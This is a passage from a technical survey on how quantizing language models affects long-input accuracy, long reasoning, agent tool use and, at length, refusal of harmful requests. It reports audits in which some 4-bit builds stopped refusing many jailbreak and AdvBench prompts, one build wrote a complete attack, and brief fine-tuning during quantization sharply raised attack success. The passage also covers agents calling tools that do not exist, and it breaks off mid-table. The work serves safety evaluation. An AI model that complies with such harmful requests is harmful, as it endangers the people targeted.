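The worst result was for Llama-3.1-70B in NF4, which lost 59 points on ONERULER. Qwen-2.5-72B, which is nearly the same size, gained 0.6 points with the same method on the same test. A developer can therefore infer little about one model from a good result on another. Long inputs do not account for all of Llama's loss, because ONERULER is mostly in languages other than English, where 4-bit models tend to lose more.

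These losses seem to conflict with Kurtić and colleagues' finding that every format kept at least 98% of the original model's RULER score. Averaging probably explains the difference. Kurtić and colleagues combined results for inputs from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, whereas Mekala and colleagues reported the long inputs separately. If a quantized model lost 10 points at the longest of six lengths and nothing at the other five, its average would fall by only 1.7 points. The quantized models themselves don't explain the difference, because both groups used the same FP8 and 4-bit GPTQ files for Llama.

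Nobody has yet shown why quantization reduces accuracy more on long inputs. Mekala and colleagues suggest that rounding errors accumulate in the calculation that encodes each token's position in the text. A longer text also contains more passages that compete with the right one, which would narrow the model's margin in favor of the right answer.

NoCHA is another hard test that can hide damage, because the original models averaged only about 30% on it, where guessing would score 25%. Average losses on it were small, but an 8-bit GPTQ version of Llama-3.1-70B lost 11.1 points. That version had no similar loss on RULER or ONERULER, so one kind of long-input test can miss a loss that another would reveal.

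### How errors build up in a long output

A multiple-choice question usually requires one decision, and a mistake on one question has no effect on the next.

When a model writes a long answer, each token it produces becomes part of the input for the next. Suppose "add" and "subtract" are almost equally likely in the third line of a calculation, and rounding the weights makes the model write "add" where the original would have written "subtract". Every later line then starts from the wrong number, so the model could work exactly like the original from then on and still reach a wrong answer.

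If each token has the same small, independent chance q of introducing a serious error that the model never corrects, the chance of at least one such error in T tokens is

P(error) = 1 − (1 − q)^T

With q at one in 100,000, a one-token answer almost never goes wrong. An 8,000-token answer goes wrong 7.7% of the time, and a 32,000-token answer 27%. If a model answers all 14,042 MMLU questions with one token each, the expected number of such errors is 0.14, so the benchmark could not detect the problem.

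Real errors are less regular than the formula assumes. Most tokens are nearly certain and unlikely to change, many changed tokens only reword a sentence, and a reasoning model can correct a mistake later in its answer. The small losses at 4 bits on GPQA-Diamond and AIME suggest that either serious errors are very rare or models correct most of them. Long answers therefore need not lose accuracy, but the formula shows why a short test cannot settle whether they do.

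Correcting mistakes takes extra tokens, which accuracy does not measure. On Terminal-Bench tasks that both versions solved, Migdał's 2-bit build took as many turns as the original but wrote about a quarter more tokens. *Quantized endpoints charge less per token but more per answer* compared companies that sell access to the same model through the marketplace OpenRouter. The model's developer served GLM 5.2 in FP8, while other companies had quantized it to 4-bit floating point. The 4-bit versions used 6% more tokens per problem, and some responses ran until they hit the token limit, so a lower price per token could still mean a higher price per answer. The companies may also differ in software and settings, so quantization may not be the cause. DeepSeek V4 Flash, whose developer trained it to run at 4 bits, behaved much more consistently across some of the same companies.

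Runaway output is much worse at 2 bits. Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues (2026) found in *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* that a 2-bit build of Qwen3-8B scored only 17.2% on MATH-500. The model often got stuck in loops, sometimes after already finding an answer. The score rose to 74.2% when software detected the loops and either used the earlier answer or passed the problem to the 16-bit model.

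Their 4-bit builds were close to lossless, so this result is weak evidence about the builds people normally approve. It does show that a test's token limit matters. A limit of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens cut the loops short and made the 2-bit model seem to need less compute than it did. At 32,000 tokens, the original model's accuracy improved, while the 2-bit model wrote far more with almost no gain.

### Does the reasoning itself change?

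Oladri, Varadaraju Priya and Wu (2026), in *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning*, argue that a quantized model can keep its accuracy while its reasoning gets worse. They tested five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on 2,000 questions about arithmetic, logic, science and general knowledge, running each model at 32-bit, 16-bit and NF4 precision. Accuracy never fell by more than 3.1 points. A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, then sorted all 30,000 written solutions into six categories.

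A correct answer with sound working counted as "no failure", and a correct answer with missing or unverifiable working as "hollow convergence". Wrong answers went into four groups:

- premise hijacking: the model accepts a false assumption and reasons correctly from it;
- shortcut collapse: it skips necessary steps or makes an unjustified leap;
- overcounting: it reaches the right result, then carries on and spoils it;
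- confidence snowballing: one early error carries through otherwise sound working.

The most striking change was in Llama-3.2-3B, where shortcut collapse rose from 44% of wrong answers at 32 bits to 78% in NF4, while confidence snowballing fell from 15.8% to 0.2%. Oladri and colleagues conclude that the 4-bit model can no longer sustain a long chain of steps and jumps to an answer instead.

Llama-3.3-70B's labels are too unreliable to support that conclusion with much confidence. Two people who labelled 300 solutions agreed on 93% of them, which shows that people can apply the categories consistently, but not that Llama-3.3-70B did. When a second language model labelled 600 solutions, its labels matched Llama-3.3-70B's on 71.3% of them, but on none of the 36 cases of confidence snowballing. The match rate for shortcut collapse was higher, at 80.6%.

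Even the published examples include correct solutions labelled as wrong. One gives 150 miles as the distance a car covers in 2.5 hours at 60 mph. Another gives 48 as the total number of marbles when Sam has 12 and John has three times as many. If the full set contains similar labelling errors, some of the solutions counted as failures are correct.

The results on hollow convergence are also hard to interpret. In Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 29.9% at 32 bits to 13.8% at 16 bits, then only to 13.6% in NF4, so almost all the change came before 4-bit quantization. Hollow convergence is also a fault, so a decrease would normally count as an improvement.

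Oladri and colleagues say the effect hits the smallest models, but both affected models were Llamas, and two unaffected models, at 7 billion parameters, were smaller than the larger Llama. The rise in shortcut collapse is not yet an established effect of 4-bit quantization, but it deserves a follow-up with human labels.

### Agents that take a different route

An agent chooses actions as well as words, so it is easier to see when quantization changes its behavior. *Measuring the Task Value of Precision Upgrades in Closed-Loop Agents* (2026) defines the "first divergent state" as the earliest decision where the quantized and original models choose different kinds of action, call different tools or give a tool materially different inputs, not counting reworded messages.

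*Beyond Accuracy* (Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues, 2026) compared original and 4-bit coding agents on 115 competition problems, with three attempts at each. The agents could run their code on examples and revise it up to five times. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's accuracy barely changed after AWQ quantization: the original succeeded in 27 of 345 attempts and the quantized version in 25. But the original succeeded without running any code in 17 of its 27 successful attempts, while the quantized version needed to run code in all 25 of its own.

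Devstral, a 24-billion-parameter coding model, moved in the opposite direction. The original tried to use the tool on 42.0% of problems and the 4-bit GPTQ build on 21.4%, although both usually got the format of the request wrong. The GPTQ build's failures included fewer crashes and more wrong answers and timeouts, so safeguards against crashes would help less after switching to it.

Mehboob and colleagues found no statistically significant loss of accuracy in any of the eight quantized builds, but the test was so hard that the models succeeded too rarely to rule one out. The original Qwen2.5-Coder-32B succeeded in 48 attempts, compared with 37 for the AWQ build and 38 for the GPTQ build. Each build had more than a fifth fewer successes than the original, a difference that could still be due to chance. All six Qwen builds scored below their originals, and both Devstral builds scored above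 theirs.

On some benchmarks, a quantized agent can also make more mistakes without scoring much lower. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* used τ²-bench, in which an agent helps a simulated customer by calling software tools. On telecom tasks, a 4-bit AWQ build of Gemma-4-31B scored 65.4%, against 66.7% for the original. Yet 38.3% of the quantized model's tool calls named a tool it did not have, against 19.5% for the original.

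The score stayed level because the benchmark allows ten failed calls before it ends a conversation, and the agent usually recovered in time. When the researchers rescored the logs, counting any conversation with more than two failed calls as a failure, the gap between the two models grew from 1.3 points to 16.7. A real service may allow fewer failed calls than the benchmark if a bad call costs money or changes a customer's account.

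This was the worst of ten combinations of model and task. Errors rose significantly in only one other, from 0.26% to 1.21% of calls, and weight-only 8-bit builds showed no such rise in telecom. How often a model invented tools before quantization only partly predicted the rise. Models that almost never did so had few such errors for quantization to amplify, but another Gemma model invented tools as often as the worst-affected model at 16 bits and showed no significant rise at 4 bits.

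Most departures from the original model's sequence of actions probably do no harm. *Dynamic Mixed-Precision Routing for Efficient Multi-step LLM Interaction* (2026) reports that a few critical steps determine whether a low-precision agent fails. *SteerDistill* (2026) examined failed runs and found that quantized agents had often overlooked a task requirement or a condition in the environment. Those runs were chosen because they failed, so they show what harmful departures look like but not how common they are.

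A comparison of routes also needs a baseline, because the same agent may take a different route each time it runs. In Patodiya's test, caching alone changed most of the 4-bit agent's runs. Voss (2026) reports in *Quantization's 75% Output Divergence Threatens LLM Trust* that repeated runs were identical with the cache off. Without that baseline, a tester could easily blame quantization for differences caused by the serving software.

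### Do heavily trained models lose more?

Good results at 4 bits might not last as developers train models on more text. Ouyang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs*, made this argument using Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published copies saved throughout training. They quantized copies with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, trained on up to 206 billion tokens, and measured how much worse each became at predicting text. Their measure was the rise in loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity. The results fitted the formula

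rise in loss = 0.017 × D^0.5251 / (N^0.2261 × P^5.4967)

where D is the number of training tokens, N the number of parameters and P the number of bits per weight. Doubling the training text increases the damage by 44%, and doubling the size of the model reduces it by about 15%. Going from 4 bits to 3 makes it almost five times as large.

Ouyang and colleagues suggest an intuitive reason. Early in training the weights still change a lot, so the model has to tolerate changes to them. Later the weights settle and the model comes to rely on small differences between them, which rounding destroys.

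Within the tested range, the 4-bit effect was small. The formula gives a rise of about 0.04 for the largest Pythia model at the end of that range. The predictions of severe damage at 2 and 3 bits come from extrapolating to models trained on 100 trillion tokens.

Llama 3.1 8B can test how far the formula extrapolates, because Meta trained it on roughly 15 trillion tokens, over 70 times as many as the Pythia copies. For a model of that size, the formula predicts that loss will rise by 0.40 at exactly 4 bits, or by 0.13 at the 4.89 bits that Q4_K_M averages. Kurt measured perplexities of 7.32 for the original and 7.56 for the Q4_K_M build, which is a rise in loss of only 0.03. The Pythia formula therefore overestimates the damage about fourfold, even at the higher bit count. Ouyang and colleagues fitted separate constants for Llama and Qwen models, so the formula's general shape may be right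 even though the Pythia constants do not carry over.

The 2026 results are consistent with this. Qwen3.8 27B, a far more recent model than Pythia, kept its scores at 4 bits and did only somewhat worse in the build labelled 2-bit, a 10.7 GB file that averages about 3 bits per weight. These results are evidence against the prediction of heavy losses at 4 bits. But none of the tests compares the same model at different stages of training, so they cannot rule out the underlying trend that extra training does harm.

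Model size doesn't reliably predict the loss either. The smallest reasoning model in Kurtić and colleagues' tests lost the most, as expected from the formula, but among Mehboob and colleagues' coding agents, the largest model lost the most. The worst loss Mekala and colleagues found was in a model with 70 billion parameters.

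## Do quantized models still refuse the same requests?

Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with a crime. Standard benchmarks do not test whether a quantized model still refuses them. MMLU and GSM8K contain nothing that a model should refuse, so a quantized model could comply with every harmful request and keep its full score. *The model you audit is not the model you ship* (Ferrara, 2026) reports that developers usually evaluate the model at full precision, apply the result to the compressed version and rarely recheck.

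In the worst cases found by several audits that tested refusal directly, small 4-bit models stopped refusing between a fifth and almost half of the harmful prompts, while the quality of their ordinary output stayed about the same. Refusal hardly changed in other 4-bit builds. The results differ partly because the builds themselves differ and partly because of how researchers ran and graded the tests.

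### Measuring refusal

A refusal test needs two sets of prompts. The first contains harmful requests, either stated plainly, as in the commonly used AdvBench, or presented through a jailbreak, which uses a story, a role or some other trick to try to get around the model's training. The second contains harmless requests that look harmful, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. XSTest is a well-known collection of these. Testers call it over-refusal when a model refuses such a harmless request.

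Suppose the original model refuses 95% of harmful prompts and 5% of harmless ones. A quantized build that refuses 88% of the harmful prompts has become more permissive if it now refuses 1% of the harmless ones, but worse at telling the two kinds apart if it refuses 12%. A tester who used only harmful prompts would see the same seven-point drop in both cases.

Refusal rates can hide flips just as accuracy can. Chat models often commit themselves to refusing or complying within the first few words, so one near-tie there can flip the whole response. In an example from *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026), a 16-bit model refused a request, and its NF4 build wrote out a complete, usable attack without any jailbreak. That establishes that refusals can flip, but not how often they do. (Whether rounding affects refusals more than random noise of the same size is the subject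 of *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026).)

Researchers then have to grade the responses. The cheapest method is a program that searches for stock phrases such as "I cannot help with that." It misses refusals in unusual words, and it can count a response as a refusal when the model apologizes and then gives the instructions anyway. A language model acting as judge reads the whole response and handles both cases better, though judges differ over partial refusals, such as harmful instructions surrounded by warnings. Human labels are the best check on either method, but they are expensive. Garbled output needs its own category because a model that writes nonsense has neither refused nor helped.

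Some audits report attack success instead. This is the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer, so a higher figure is worse.

### Steady quality, fewer refusals

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested whether a developer could skip safety tests on a build whose output quality had held up. The audit covers six models with 1.2 to 7.6 billion parameters: Phi-2, Mistral-7B, and two sizes each of Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5. The data has 51 rows, each for one model in one format. Five are AWQ builds, six are GPTQ builds, and 40 are GGUF files that range from 16 bits per weight down to about 2.5. Six of the GGUF rows serve as baselines, at 16 bits for the four smaller models and at Q8_0 for the two larger ones.

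Each row is based on 735 quality prompts, covering tasks such as summarization, coding and creative writing, and 468 safety prompts. The refusal rates come from 220 of the safety prompts, made up of 100 from AdvBench and 120 jailbreaks. The rest test truthfulness and social bias. Kadadekar scored quality mainly by BERTScore, which compares the meaning of an answer with that of a reference answer, but also used ROUGE-L, which measures shared sequences of words, and a coherence score.

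Kadadekar calls a row a "hidden danger" if refusal fell by at least 10 points while quality rose or fell by no more than 2. Nine of the 45 quantized rows met both criteria, including seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds. Across the nine rows, refusal fell by 12 to 68 points. A tenth row, the Q2_K build of Mistral-7B, narrowly missed the quality cutoff because its BERTScore fell by 2.12 points.

Banterhearts' *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026) gives the underlying refusal rates from two graders, a program that checks for about 15 wording patterns and a language model, Gemma 3 12B. The table omits two of the nine rows, the AWQ and GPTQ builds of Mistral-7B, whose refusal rates fell by 15.9 and 12.3 points as measured by the program.

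| Build | Change in BERTScore | Refusal by wording patterns | Refusal by judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, GPTQ | +8.49 | 93.6% → 25.5% | 100.0% → 55.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, AWQ | +8.27 | 93.6% → 31.8% | 100.0% → 62.6% |
| Phi-2, GPTQ | +3.21 | 58.6% → 3.2% | 70.0% → 41.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AWQ | −0.83 | 76.4% → 53.6% | 100.0% → 77.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GPTQ | 0.00 | 76.4% → 55.5% | 100.0% → 78.2% |
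| Llama-3.2-1B, Q3_K_S | +0.98 | 93.6% → 80.0% | 100.0% → 96.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Q2_K | +2.39 | 93.2% → 80.9% | 99.8% → 96.1% |

The four AWQ and GPTQ builds of Qwen models also refused less often, by 14 to 48 points as measured by the patterns. The rule did not cover them because their quality dropped too, so an ordinary quality check would have caught them.

Refusal changed much less in GGUF builds. Judged refusal changed by at most 2.73 points in any Q4_K_M build, compared with as much as 56.8 points for AWQ and 51.4 for GPTQ, even though Q4_K_M uses less than one bit per weight more than either.

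Kadadekar also correlated each quality measure with each safety measure, separately for each model. Each of the 36 pairings had a positive correlation for some models and a negative one for others. This is weak evidence because each correlation is based on only five to eight formats. The individual builds in the table are much more direct evidence against the shortcut.

### How much depends on the grader?

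Kadadekar's rule uses the wording patterns. The builds in the last two rows of the table would not meet it on the judge's scores, because both lost less than four points by that measure. The two measures also differ for a build that passed, the Q4_K_M version of Llama-3.2-3B. It lost ten points by the patterns but none by the judge, because the judge counted every response as a refusal before and after quantization.

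The Mistral rows are doubtful too. The patterns found refusals in 23.6% of the baseline model's responses, while the judge found them in 91.3%. Mistral tends to refuse in hedged language that the patterns do not cover, so a drop of 12 or 16 points may partly reflect a change of phrasing.

That leaves five builds, from three models, whose quality held steady but whose refusals fell sharply according to both graders. Their judged losses range from 21.8 to 44.3 points, too large to be explained by the choice of 220 prompts.

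Kadadekar had a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabel 11,470 responses. It agreed with the first judge on 89.9% of them and was stricter about harmful content wrapped in disclaimers. Kadadekar reports that none of the ten flagged rows changed category. This is useful support for the results on the five builds, but it doesn't resolve the problem with the Q3_K_S row, because the first judge had already put that loss well below ten points. No human graded the responses, so any mistakes that both judges share would remain.

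### Quantization or something else?

Another problem with the AWQ and GPTQ results is that Banterhearts ran those builds in the Transformers library, but ran the GGUF files, including the 16-bit baselines, in a program called Ollama. Any difference between the two programs therefore looks like an effect of quantization.

The quality scores give some reason to suspect that the AWQ and GPTQ runs shared a difference in software or settings. The two methods choose rounded weights in quite different ways, yet they raised Llama-3.2-1B's BERTScore by almost the same amount, 8.3 and 8.5 points, and its ROUGE-L by 25.8 and 27.3. Rounding does not normally improve a model that much. Banterhearts attributes the gain to compliance, on the grounds that a long helpful answer scores higher than a short refusal, but the quality prompts in Kadadekar's audit were ordinary tasks with nothing to refuse. A shared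 difference seems a likelier explanation, and it could have affected refusal as well.

One possible explanation for changes in refusal is a problem with the chat format. Chat models learn to expect markers that show where the user's message ends and their own reply begins, and much of their safety training uses that format. Park and colleagues (2026) argue in *Quantization Breaks the Format* that weight compression undermines the safety of this format in models that run on users' own devices. A tester can also break the format by accident, since Ollama normally adds the markers automatically but Transformers leaves them to the tester's code. After GPTQ quantization, Phi-2's most common opening changed from an apology to what looks like the start of a worksheet answer. This is consistent with either a lost chat format or damage to the weights. Banterhearts reports using the same prompt templates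 for every weight format of a model, which counts against an accidental formatting error.

The AWQ and GPTQ builds of Qwen2.5-1.5B ran in the same program, so software cannot explain the difference between their refusal rates, which the judge put at 75.5% and 62.3%, respectively, down from 91.8%. Rounding, or something else about the individual builds, must account for that difference. To separate the effects of the software from those of the builds, someone would have to run the 16-bit originals in Transformers on the same harmful prompts.

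Individual builds can also be defective. Banterhearts made one AWQ and one GPTQ build per model with default settings, and the AWQ software failed on Phi-2 altogether. A second build with different calibration data might refuse more or less often. The results support a warning about these particular files better than they support Banterhearts' advice never to use AWQ or GPTQ where safety matters.

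The audit is only indirect evidence on whether benchmark accuracy is an adequate proxy for quality. Kadadekar included MMLU and ARC questions but left them out of the rule, so it is unclear whether an accuracy check would have flagged some of the same builds. The models are also small. Larger models flip fewer answers in other tests, so a result at one billion parameters may not carry over to 70 billion.

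### Using the wording as a warning sign

Builds with large losses also worded their remaining refusals differently. Llama-3.2-1B's most common opening was "I can't assist with", and after GPTQ it became "I can't fulfill that". Other openings multiplied, and the refusals grew longer by an average of 68 tokens. Kadadekar turned this pattern into a screening score, the Refusal Template Stability Index:

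score = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃ + w₄φ₄

Each φ is the size of the change in one feature, scaled from 0 to 1 across the builds in the audit. The features are the share of refusals that begin with the most common opening, the share with an opening that appears only once, how evenly refusals are distributed across openings, and the average length of a refusal. Each weight w is proportional to how strongly its feature correlated with refusal loss.

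A score under 0.10 counts as low risk. Of the 45 quantized rows, 23 were low risk, and none of the ten flagged rows was among them. The GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.43, in the high band. The share of one-off openings alone worked nearly as well as the score, identifying nine of the ten flagged rows.

These figures overstate the screen's performance, because Kadadekar chose the features, weights and cutoff using the same 45 rows. Recomputing the weights with each row left out in turn gave the same result, but the features and cutoff stayed fixed. Even at face value, the ten out of ten has a 95% interval that extends down to 72%. The test is also partly circular, because when a build starts refusing in new words, the wording patterns miss more of its refusals, so the measured loss rises together with the screening score even if the model refuses just as often.

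The screen saves little work because computing it requires the build's responses to harmful prompts, which a developer could have graded instead. Kadadekar paid about $25 for the second judge's labels on all 11,470 responses.

Measurements of the models' activations were less useful for detecting lost refusal. Researchers can estimate a "refusal direction", a pattern in a model's activations that separates harmful from harmless prompts. In all the AWQ and GPTQ builds, this direction stayed almost the same as in the original model, with a cosine similarity above 0.97, even in builds that had lost much of their refusal. A model can apparently still separate harmful from harmless prompts internally but fail to refuse the harmful ones.

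### Audits that found smaller changes

Prasad and Pal found a much milder effect in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (June 2026). They varied quantization and temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, in a factorial design to separate their effects. Quantization was roughly neutral for safety in seven of the eight models. The exception was SmolLM3-3B, where 4-bit AWQ raised attack success from 34.5% to 44.1%.

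Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, also found little change in some 4-bit builds. On the English part of MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts, the original Gemma-7B responded safely 92.9% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the AWQ build and 93.4% for the GPTQ build. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 83.3% to 80.6% under AWQ, and nearly half of that drop was an increase in invalid output. The standard deviation of these scores is about three points for Llama, so the drop could easily be noise. They conclude in their abstract that quantization consistently degrades safety, but that conclusion also covers Korean and Arabic, and the English results for these builds give it little support.

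Testers should count invalid output separately. In the SmoothQuant build of Gemma-7B, 99.8% of responses were invalid and the unsafe rate was zero, so counting only harmful answers would make the model look perfectly safe.

Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) made the widest comparison of methods in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability of Large Language Models*. They tested 66 quantized variants of four models, using six quantization methods and four safety benchmarks. One benchmark was their own set of 1,067 difficult questions, for which people labelled 4,268 answers. Every kind of method could reduce safety, and no single method was best across models, bit widths and benchmarks.

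The quantization method that best preserves safety in one model can be the worst for another. In an earlier round of tests on two models, a method called QUIK kept Llama-3.1-8B safest at 4 bits but did worst on Mistral-7B. AWQ was the best choice for Mistral but showed weaknesses on Llama. Most safety losses at 4 bits were small, and those at 2 bits were larger, especially for Llama.

Kharinaev and colleagues also included a control, an "abliterated" Llama modified to remove its tendency to refuse. It was easy to distinguish from the ordinary model by its answers to their open-ended questions, but not by its score on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test with 11,435 questions about safety. The abliterated version even did better on SafetyBench's questions about illegal activities. The 4-bit versions also scored higher on this test than the originals, on average. A model can pick the safe option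 from a list and still write the harmful answer when a user asks for it. Adding a multiple-choice safety test to the usual benchmarks would therefore do little to help a developer detect lost refusals.

### When quantization includes more training

Some methods train the model further while quantizing it, so that the weights can adapt to the rounding. In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that this training can weaken refusal more than the rounding does. They tested Llama-2-7B-Chat with three such methods, each using only ten training examples. The examples were harmless conversations in one version and harmful requests with harmful answers in another. The original model had an attack success rate of 0.3% on AdvBench.

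| Method | 8-bit, harmless examples | 4-bit, harmless examples | 8-bit, harmful examples | 4-bit, harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQLM | 17.1% | 18.5% | 75.3% | 77.4% |
| LLM-QAT | 15.1% | 16.9% | 65.4% | 71.2% |
| QLoRA | 41.7% | 42.3% | 83.2% | 85.3% |

The paper's text gives values up to 15 points different for a few of the harmful-example results, but the pattern is the same.

The extra training probably caused most of the damage. If rounding were the main cause, the 8-bit builds should have done much better than the 4-bit ones, but with harmless examples the difference is under two points for every method. This fits earlier findings, cited in the paper, that even slight fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. The damage did not show up in conversation quality. The 4-bit LLM-QAT build scored 6.71 on MT-Bench, slightly above the original's 6.65, while complying with about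 one harmful request in six.

AWQ, which involves no such training, raised Llama's attack success rate by 12.6 percentage points at 4 bits and 9.3 at 8 bits. Chen and colleagues tested AWQ with altered sampling settings, including a high temperature, because those settings can themselves break down refusals. With these settings, the attack success rate was 29.8% for the original model and 42.4% for the 4-bit build. The 42.4% should not be compared with the original's 0.3% rate, which was measured under different settings.

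Chen and colleagues also propose a repair. It uses the original model to help build a set of preferred and rejected responses, then trains the quantized model to favour the preferred ones. To protect the model's other abilities, it changes only the weights that matter most for safety. They report that this restored safety to about the original's level, even after quantization with harmful examples, with little loss of usefulness. Because the repair involves further training, earlier test results for the original or unrepaired model may not apply to the repaired one.

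### Why the audits disagree

Two of the audits quantized Gemma-7B with AWQ and got different results. Chen and colleagues found that 4-bit AWQ raised the model's attack success rate from 9.4% to 17.9%, while Al Hakim and colleagues found that its unsafe responses fell from 6.9% to 6.2%. The prompts came from different collections, and Chen and colleagues chose sampling settings meant to stress the model's refusals. A model that refuses by a wide margin under normal settings may have many more near-ties between refusing and complying under those settings, and rounding the weights can change the outcome of a near-tie. Both results could be correct for the conditions tested.

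Sampling alone can change whether a model refuses a request. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured how often refusal decisions changed between repeated runs of the same model on 876 harmful prompts. For Llama 3.1 8B, the flip rate was 5.1% at temperature zero and 23.6% at temperature 1.0. An audit that runs each prompt once at a high temperature will therefore record many flips that quantization did not cause. To isolate the effect of quantization, an audit needs repeated runs and a paired comparison.

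The choice of model matters at least as much. Llama-3.2-1B lost over a third of its judged refusals when quantized with AWQ, while Gemma-7B lost none in Al Hakim and colleagues' test. Size may be part of the reason, since Prasad and Pal's one fragile model and Kadadekar's worst cases are all small, but small models are not fragile in general. In Q4_K_M form, Llama-3.2-1B still refused 99.5% of harmful prompts, according to the judge.

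### Refusal at 8 bits and at 4

Rounding the weights to 8 bits usually barely changes the refusal rate. In Kadadekar's audit, no Q8_0 build moved judged refusal by more than 2.6 points, though there were only four. Al Hakim and colleagues found changes of about half a point or less in Gemma-7B with FP8 and another 8-bit method. The exceptions are the broken SmoothQuant build, Chen and colleagues' 8-bit AWQ build under altered sampling, and the methods that add training, for which bit width hardly mattered.

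At 4 bits, the effect on refusal varies much more. Q4_K_M preserved judged refusal in all six of Kadadekar's models, and refusal also held up in most of Prasad and Pal's models. AWQ and GPTQ builds range from no measurable change to losses of more than 40 points, even if software differences account for part of the largest losses. A developer can't predict the change in a new build from the label "4-bit" or the name of the method, and steady output quality did not rule out a large loss. Running a few hundred harmful prompts and scoring the responses with a competent judge would have revealed the worst builds in an afternoon.

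Much less is known about over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Kadadekar uses the term for rows where quality fell and refusal rose, but the prompts refused were harmful, so a user would want them refused. Neither that audit nor Chen and colleagues' assessment included harmless requests that look harmful. A quantized model that began refusing ordinary questions about medicines or computer security could have passed both.

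## Does refusal change because of the rounding itself or because of any small disturbance?

The audits show that refusal can change after quantization, but not why. Rounding to 4 bits is one of many ways to alter a model's weights by the same amount. Refusal may be so fragile that any alteration of that size would change it, or the particular rounding errors in a build may happen to push the model toward refusing or complying.

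A disturbance that favors neither refusal nor compliance can still shift the refusal rate consistently in one direction. Suppose a model narrowly refuses 60 prompts and narrowly complies with 20, and any disturbance flips a quarter of each group. The model then loses 15 refusals and gains 5. If quantization changes refusal in this way, the direction of the change depends on the model, and random noise as large as the rounding error should have the same effect. Every 4-bit build of a model should also show the same effect, so a developer could measure it once per model.

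If refusal changes because of the specific pattern of rounding errors, random noise should have no consistent effect, and reversing the errors should reverse the change. One 4-bit build of a model could then refuse more often than the original while another refuses less often, so developers would have to test each build.

### What random noise does

Enough random noise weakens refusal. In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) added noise to the weights of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and measured attack success on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. According to one grader, the success rate was 10.7% for the original model, 16.7% with the strongest noise and 21.0% with 4-bit weights. Yet the strongest noise damaged text prediction far more, raising perplexity from 8.3 to 20.8, while quantization raised it only to 9.0. Two other graders found more successful attacks with the strongest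 noise than with quantization. But all three found fewer with a weaker level of noise, even though it raised perplexity to 13.9. This is only a hint that rounding affects refusal in a way that noise does not, because Liu and colleagues did not match the noise to the size of the rounding error.

Small amounts of random noise in the weights may have almost no effect on refusal. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) measured safety while moving models' weights along random directions, and found what it calls a safety basin. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes this as a region where safety stays flat for small random steps and collapses abruptly at the edge. But rounding moves the weights in one particular direction, and the basin may be narrower in that direction than in the random ones tested.

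Studies of ordinary performance have compared rounding with noise of equal size, and the results depend on the model. Gong, Liu and colleagues (*What Makes Quantization for Large Language Models Hard?*, 2024) added artificial errors as large as those from W8A8 rounding. These hurt BLOOM models about as much as rounding did, but hurt LLaMA models much more. Errors concentrated on small values almost destroyed performance, while errors proportional to each value did the least damage. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) reports that a 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 61.8% on multiple-choice questions with 4-bit rounding and 50.0% with matched noise. A 0.6-billion-parameter model scored 35.1% with rounding, between the 38.6% and 33.4% it scored with two draws of noise.

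When developers quantize activations, the size of the rounding error can matter more than its pattern. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) first applied a rotation, which spreads large activations over many channels. Noise of the same size as the rounding error then reproduced 81 to 121% of the damage on a pattern-copying test, but only about 60% on a retrieval test in two of the models. None of these comparisons measured refusal.

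### A matched test of refusal

*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, November 2026) makes the comparison for refusal in three chat models, Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, quantized mainly with the default 4-bit rounding of mlx-lm, a program for running models on Apple computers. Kaya wrote down the main tests and decision rules before collecting the relevant data, but in a private repository rather than a public registry.

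Each build answered the same prompts as its original in two settings. In the forced start, Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to each of 562 harmful requests and let the model continue. In the free start, the model wrote the whole reply to each of 400 jailbreak prompts. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model judged whether each reply did what the prompt asked.

Kaya also made an 8-bit build of each model as a control. These builds predicted ordinary text almost exactly as well as the originals, so the number of labels they changed is a baseline for how many change when a model has not changed in any important way.

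That baseline is high. Rerunning an original model always gave identical text, but 65% to 93% of the 8-bit builds' forced-start replies differed from the original's in at least one token. The judge's label changed on 9.6% of prompts for Qwen2.5-3B, 10.1% for Llama-3.2-3B and 3.0% for Qwen3-4B. These changes nearly cancelled out, leaving net shifts of +0.7, −1.2 and −1.2 percentage points respectively, and all three 95% intervals included zero. At 4 bits, the share of changed labels roughly doubled.

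Random sampling had a similar effect. When the original Llama answered each forced-start prompt twice with random sampling, the two replies had different labels 18.9% of the time. The labels differed 19.4% of the time when one reply came from the original and the other from the 4-bit build. A net shift in refusals well beyond that of the 8-bit build is therefore much stronger evidence that rounding itself changes refusal than a list of prompts the quantized model stopped refusing, which is weak evidence by itself.

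### Two shifts in opposite directions

Two of the 4-bit builds passed that test. The table gives the percentage-point change in harmful or compliant replies, so a positive number means the build refused less.

| Model | Forced start, 8-bit | Forced start, 4-bit | Free start, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +0.7 | **+6.2** | −2.3 |
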